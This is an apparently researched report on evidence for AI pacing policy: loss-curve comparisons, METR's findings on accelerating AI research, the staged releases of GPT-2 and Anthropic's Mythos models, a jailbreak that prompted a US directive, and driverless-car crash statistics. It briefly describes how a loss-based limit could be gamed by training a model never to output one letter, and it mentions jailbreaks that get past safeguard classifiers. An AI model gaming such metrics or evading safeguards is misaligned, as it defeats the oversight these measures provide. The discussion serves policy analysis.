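Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 7. If one company's system splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other's splits it into 14, their averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second model looks much better than the first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple comparison would distort Anthropic's figures in this way, since Anthropic uses more tokens per word than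 OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem.

OpenAI's own record may have a similar flaw. The company changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method produced fewer tokens, later models would look worse than they were. The decline before 2026 would then have been steeper than it appears, and the acceleration less than sevenfold. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

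Companies would have more reason to distort these figures if the figures determined what they were allowed to do than if they reported them only for information. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but describe an easy way to cheat. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would be almost as useful as before, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give that letter a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch this trick, but perhaps not subtler ones.

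### What caused the acceleration

Faster progress in pretraining could be a sign that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it could also have more ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and caught up on computing power, all within a few months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, as two years of research coming to fruition.

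On that view, the two periods should be averaged. Averaging three years at the old pace with six months at the new one, using METR's fitted lines, gives a fall of about 0.04 a year, only twice the old pace.

The explanations predict different things, and more disclosure could help to separate them:

| Explanation | Loss at a given amount of training compute | Pace of improvement in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
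| OpenAI trained much larger models | Little change | Depends on how fast compute grows |
| Accumulated human research arrived at once | One large improvement | Slows once the backlog is used up |
| AI is speeding up research | Continuing improvement | Stays high or increases |

OpenAI published its models' losses by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would test the first explanation directly. Both figures are needed, because losses alone cannot show whether a company found a better method or bought more chips, and compute alone misses gains in efficiency.

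Two broader capability indexes did not depart from their trends when the loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December about this difference. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone tests this explanation, a sceptic can reasonably say that the acceleration has appeared in how well models predict OpenAI's code but not yet in what they can do.

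### Reporting how much research AI does

Loss measures the result of research regardless of who did it, so someone has to examine the companies' internal research to find out how much AI contributed. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026, in the review that Anthropic heavily redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

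Another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration uses only public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress on a public capability index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and was about the same size, so it may be the same one-time gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and finds no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools.

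If companies had to report how far they had automated research, outsiders could examine this question without relying on one redacted review, but the simplest measures are easy to misread. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The increase in research may therefore be much smaller than the increase in code, which is easy to produce in bulk.

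In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies to publish data on how fast their training methods are improving. How they measure this matters because some improvements work better in larger runs. In one invented example, a new design saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A company that always tested its methods at the largest scale it could afford might mistake the benefits of more compute for the benefits of better ideas. Davidson guesses that companies already measure this progress every few months, in which case a reporting duty would require little new work.

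*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. To enforce such a limit, officials would need an agreed measure of speed, which companies would have to report.

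A useful report would give the training compute and loss of each large run, the efficiency of the company's methods at several fixed scales, and the share of experiments that AI agents designed and ran. Rivals would learn from all of this, but delaying publication by six months or a year would protect some of its commercial value, and researchers could still use the figures to test forecasts made before publication.

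### Disputes about pace and disputes about danger

This kind of evidence can arrive quickly. METR's analysis took two days, and critics offered another explanation within about a week. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). By contrast, the US order produced no public figures in nearly fifteen months, and the laboratory trial of AI help for novices took more than a year to affect forecasts. OpenAI could move fast because it already had the data.

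Evidence about the pace of AI progress has also changed at least one informed person's mind. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes shifting strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon after seeing METR's findings about Anthropic. Davidson shifted only moderately towards expecting this to set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For that to happen, better models have to do more research, the extra research has to be useful even if computing power is scarce, and it has to lead to better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the second, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

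An intelligence explosion would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, so disclosure should change forecasts of catastrophe even less than forecasts of an intelligence explosion. This fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which questions about AI capabilities and economic growth were mostly weak cruxes. The typical sceptic in that study already expected very powerful AI this century. If it came sooner, people would have less time to prepare, but that would not show that they will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts also concern how quickly people and institutions adopt AI, which disclosures about training cannot show.

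The 2026 expert panel's forecasts of catastrophe depended more on the pace of AI progress, so a few years of reported training loss and compute could show its members whether progress was slow or rapid. The remaining disagreement would be about how much risk rapid progress carries, which cannot be determined from compute or loss figures.

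## Staged release of AI models

Training figures describe a model before the public uses it, so developers stage a release partly to learn what people do with the model while few have it. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2 by publishing successively larger versions that anyone could download. In 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages by controlling who could use them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

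GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs of news or fiction. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration instead. People disagreed about whether cheap, convincing machine-written text would lead to serious misuse, such as disinformation. Critics, including many academic researchers, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

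OpenAI published the smallest version at once and the other three over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported with the final release. Cornell was one of four research partners. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise the model's writing after the model was trained further. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model.

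Cornell's first result made OpenAI more cautious. In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the samples. Later credibility scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model, because doubling the model's size had raised the score by only 0.19 points.

Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had tried. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text generated by the full model, but OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time would falsely flag 50,000 of every million articles written by people.

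By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it could not monitor people who ran the published versions on their own computers, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not stop others from building similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, as arguing that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of something so easy to copy, but thought the precedent might help with later models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for completing the last stage.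 Other developers had released larger models by November, and it went ahead mainly to give future developers a full test case of staged release.

At least one opponent changed his mind. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated OpenAI's model and promised to publish the replica in defiance of the company. He later decided against it because he was persuaded that researchers needed to make caution a habit before somebody built something truly dangerous. The argument that persuaded him was about future models and relied little on what OpenAI's partners had found.

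People were still arguing about GPT-2's staged release six years later. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described its handling of the model as "outsized caution", left over from a time when the company expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who was closely involved in the release, denied that anyone had based the decision on such a jump. He saw the staged release as an early example of the learning from use that OpenAI now recommends, and worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that anyone who judges a fast-improving technology by the harm already observed will respond too late.

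The two sides in this later argument disagreed about whether caution is a mistake if it turns out to be unnecessary. Neither relied on evidence of serious misuse of GPT-2, and more data about the model would not have helped resolve the disagreement.

### The Mythos preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

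| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release; Glasswing partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government directive |
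| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 goes on general release; vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first weeks that they rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the UK AI Security Institute, which is outside the partnership, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

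Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic concluded that checking and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the main obstacle to security. Testing the model's hacking ability alone would not have revealed this problem.

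The preview therefore confirmed that Mythos could find many serious flaws. It did not test the claim used to justify the restriction, that criminals would cause severe harm if they had the model too. Every partner was defending software, so nobody could observe how much an attacker would gain.

There is little evidence about whether sceptics of the restriction changed their minds. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me", but that was a reaction to the announcement, before any results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June survey, forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel interpreted Anthropic's decision in opposite ways. Those who expected a government to restrict a release in the near future took the decision as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to warrant this, while those who expected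 a restriction later argued that voluntary restraint made government action less necessary.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the announcement of Mythos appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation. On 2 June the president signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic had been working with the government on that approach for weeks, so the order reflects the company's advice as well as the model's results.

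### Two versions of one model

Also on 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, judging that its new safeguards were strong enough.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older, weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of searching, outsiders had not found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test.

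These were substantive tests, and the week between the two announcements may only mean that the work was nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic had not published a standard for the safeguards, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had met the condition or Anthropic had relaxed it.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter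 did not give details of the security concern.

The concern was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found, which made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

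The comparison measured the jailbreak's marginal risk, which the California Report had urged officials to consider. The jailbreak was real, but Anthropic's evidence suggested that it gave an attacker almost nothing new. Without the comparison, officials could not have told whether the jailbreak was minor or serious.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. That is fast compared with the other official decisions in this field, but the government's reason is unclear. By then Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Officials may have concluded that the original problem was minor, or that the classifier had fixed it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked to "analyze and approve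 Fable 5", which fits either explanation. Most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the pause frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. Some of the people who lost access were using the models to defend software. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

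Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. If officials and developers had accepted such a scale before June, they would have known which comparison to run first, though they could still have disagreed about whether to act.

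### Why waiting can be worth its cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the general case for delaying projects that cannot be undone, such as building on a wild valley. They showed that if waiting would bring new information, the expected benefits of acting now must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to use that information. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

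Suppose full access to a model is worth 10 units in each of two periods, and limited access is worth 4. There is a 5% chance that full release would cause 200 units of harm, and one period of limited access would reveal whether that danger is real.

- Releasing at once is worth 10 + 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 10.
- Never widening access is worth 4 + 4 = 8.
- Staging is worth 4 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 10 if the model is safe and 4 if it is not, which gives 4 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 13.7.

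Someone who compared only immediate release with permanent restriction would choose immediate release and miss the best option, staging. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, immediate release is worth 20 − 200*p* and staging is worth 14 − 6*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is about 3.1%.

| Chance that the harm is real | Release at once | Stage | Never widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 19.8 | 14.0 | 8 |
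| 3.1% | 13.8 | 13.8 | 8 |
| 5% | 10 | 13.7 | 8 |
| 20% | −20 | 12.8 | 8 |

People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about staging. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would think staging wastes nearly 6 units, while someone who puts it at 20% would think immediate release is reckless. But both would want to widen access if the first stage produced reassuring results that they trusted.

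The example also shows why GPT-2's staged release remains hard to judge. At a 5% risk, staging is the right choice, but 19 times out of 20 the danger will turn out not to be real and the delay will look unnecessary, so one harmless release is weak evidence of whether the caution was sensible.

Delay is worth much less if the developer can reverse a release. Suppose the developer could withdraw a fully released model after one period, limiting the harm to 20. Releasing at once would then be worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 in the first period and 9.7 in the second. The total of 18.7 is more than staging is worth.

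### What limits the learning

The example assumes that the first stage always reveals a real danger. If it did so only half the time, and the developer widened access whenever nothing had gone wrong, staging would be worth 8.85, less than releasing at once. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, the first stage has to catch at least 62% of real dangers to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would prefer never to widen access unless the first stage caught at least 88%. The people most worried about AI need the most informative first stage, as is also true of tests that models can recognise.

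Real previews have trouble meeting that standard because developers select the early users. Glasswing partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which excludes the people most likely to misuse the model. Their absence matters because developers may not predict how people will misuse a model. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it caught hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not expected or had not thought would be common. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products. It had limited the length of the model's answers to prevent disinformation, but learned from a pilot study that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

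Early users may also keep quiet about problems so that they don't lose access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose these users. The board could select a wider range of users and protect those who report unflattering results.

A preview can show what a model is able to do and how ordinary users behave, but it will usually miss dangers that depend on a few unusual people. If one user in 100,000 would find a way to do something disastrous with a model, a preview with 5,000 users has about a 5% chance of including such a person. A release to 100 million people would include about 1,000 of them.

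The model may also change between stages. Anthropic previewed one Mythos model and then released another, Mythos 5, to the partners. In an automated assessment at launch, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8's. The results of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which the same model acted against real people, were less reassuring. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Nolan that learning from deployment works best if each release differs only slightly from the last, which he doubted would be true of OpenAI's systems.

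Competition limits how long a developer can usefully delay a wider release. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once one of them releases such a model, the first developer gains little from holding back its own. A short delay can still help if people use it to fix software, but only 75 of 530 reported flaws had been repaired by late May, so defenders needed most of that time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

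A developer can also lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Nobody can recall weights that people have copied, so the final stage is irreversible for openly published models. The June directive showed that a company can withdraw a model it hosts almost immediately. Hosting also lets the company monitor how people use the model. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, whereas OpenAI had no such record for GPT-2.

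### Who decides when to widen access

The developer made the decision in both cases. OpenAI listened to its partners but set its own timetable, and Anthropic decided when its safeguards were good enough. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, but Anthropic still set the criteria and chose which applicants to accept. Sceptics can suspect such a company of advertising its product's power, and people worried about AI can suspect it of widening access because rivals are catching up. The company cannot easily dispel either suspicion by publishing its own findings.

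The US government intervened in June using export controls, which were designed for goods and technology crossing borders. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Nationality is a poor predictor of who would misuse a model, and the directive did not specify what evidence would end the restriction. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. It has promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, but this arrangement remains voluntary.

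No major AI law in force in 2026 requires a developer to release a model in stages or to publish its findings before widening access. The EU's code of practice mentions staged access as one possible safety measure, and the European Commission can restrict a model's release under Article 93 of the AI Act. California requires a report from large developers when they release a new frontier model, but doesn't require another when they give more people access to it. Regulators in other fields have gone further. California widens its permits for driverless cars in stages, and US officials relaxed their controls on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and early 1980s as evidence came in.

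Experts and superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel see a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June directive did not count as such a restriction because Fable 5 was already public.

A rule designed to produce evidence could work without giving officials a veto. It could require developers to state before a preview what they wanted to learn, which results would delay the next stage and how long the preview would last. Developers would then publish the results, leaving out details of unrepaired flaws, before widening access. A fixed end date would limit the burden on people who consider the risk tiny. To satisfy those who consider it large, the rule would also have to let outsiders choose some of the early users and try to misuse the model under supervision, because a preview for defenders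 alone would not answer their main question.

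## Crash reporting and permits for driverless cars

People argued about the safety of driverless cars, an AI technology, before they measured it. In the 2010s developers argued that software would prevent many of the crashes caused by drunk, tired or distracted drivers. Doubters replied that it might handle bad weather and complicated streets poorly, or cause new kinds of crash. By the end of 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Researchers compared this record with human driving but could not tell whether the cars were more or less likely to injure or kill someone, because the cars had driven too few miles.

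### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, calculated how many miles it would take. Suppose a fleet has *F* deaths per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*nF*) when *F* is tiny. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*, the fleet must drive so far that a fleet with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of a deathless record:

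e^(−*nF*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*.

The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs can be rearranged to find *n*, the number of miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the national rate. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Americans drove, so *n* is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

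More frequent outcomes give an answer much sooner:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher than the human rate | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some failures and gives the distance a fleet that really is 20% safer would have to drive for an 80% chance that the difference is detected. Larger differences take far fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human rate needs a tenth of the distance, or about 16 million miles for injuries.

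Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, and rules designed from the start to produce knowledge and to be revised in response to it.

### What companies must report

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage, however slight. Since 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has offered separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers.

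California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced updated rules in April. Mishra (2026) reports that companies must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Fifty thousand miles is far too few to establish safety. At the human rate in the table, a driver covering that distance has about a one in ten chance of a reported crash, so a car with several times that rate could easily finish the phase without one. The requirement is better understood as a check that a car can operate at all. The DMV can also revoke a permit if a car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

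The national data come from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued in June 2021. The order covers both fully automated systems and driver assistance that a person must supervise, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). NHTSA has since amended it several times. A May 2023 amendment changed the definition of when a system counts as engaged, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). Another, in June 2025, significantly eased some of the reporting duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

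The order was due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA had said in 2025 that it would propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Instead, NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, sought approval to reinstate the data collection for three years, so the country's only national record of driverless crashes still depends on a temporary order.

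The order's largest gap is that it does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, or how many of those miles had a person at the wheel. Nuclear regulators measured the equivalent exposure in reactor-years. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not.

Driverless-car companies have given California their mileage, which can be combined with crash reports to compare crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did this and found that Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than Waymo. But Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, too few to conclude much about injuries.

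### Finding a fair human comparison

Even with mileage data, NHTSA's crash reports can't be compared directly with police records, because they include minor bumps that people seldom report. Until 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside entering a car park counted as having crashed. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. About half of all crashes by human drivers never reach the police.

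Comparisons can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and then hits a human driver, its company records one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous, although every car in the example crashed after 100 miles. A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles for both groups. For US drivers in 2022, this changes the rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

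The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, had to do much of this work by hand. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it took the reports all companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, deleted hundreds of duplicates, and discarded cases in which the automation was off or no crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes on public roads. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

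### Waymo's record

The first peer-reviewed comparisons came from Waymo itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that one, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That distance is in the range where, by Kalra and Paddock's calculations, injury data should start to show how driverless cars compare with human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also lower by statistically significant amounts, and its rate was not significantly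 higher for any type of crash. The study was the first of a driverless fleet with enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries.

IIHS then did an outside check and found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers in the same places. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

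In September 2026 Waymo updated its own figures to cover 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The table compares its crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo published.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
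| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference large enough to support a conclusion despite the small count. If chance variation in Waymo's count were the only source of error, the true reduction in serious crashes would probably lie between about 85% and 99%.

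The figure for all injuries depends on a correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. A critic who rejects the correction would put the human rate at about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

### What the miles have settled

By late 2026 it was hard to dispute that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's researchers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used different methods and found almost the same reduction in injuries. In 2020 IIHS had warned that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people. Its president now considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but thinks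 the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, NHTSA began collecting crash reports in 2021, and the IIHS study did not appear until July 2026, ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo's mileage is now within about 1% of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's other comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and a count of deaths on the same basis would include this one. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no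 deaths would barely have been statistically significant. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

People also disagree about which drivers robotaxis should be compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober driver in a new car may want a different benchmark. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined the effect of car age using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers isn't possible because nobody has mileage data for them alone.

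The results may not extend to other conditions either. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. Hawkins reported in March that some safety advocates still call the data incomplete (*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*).

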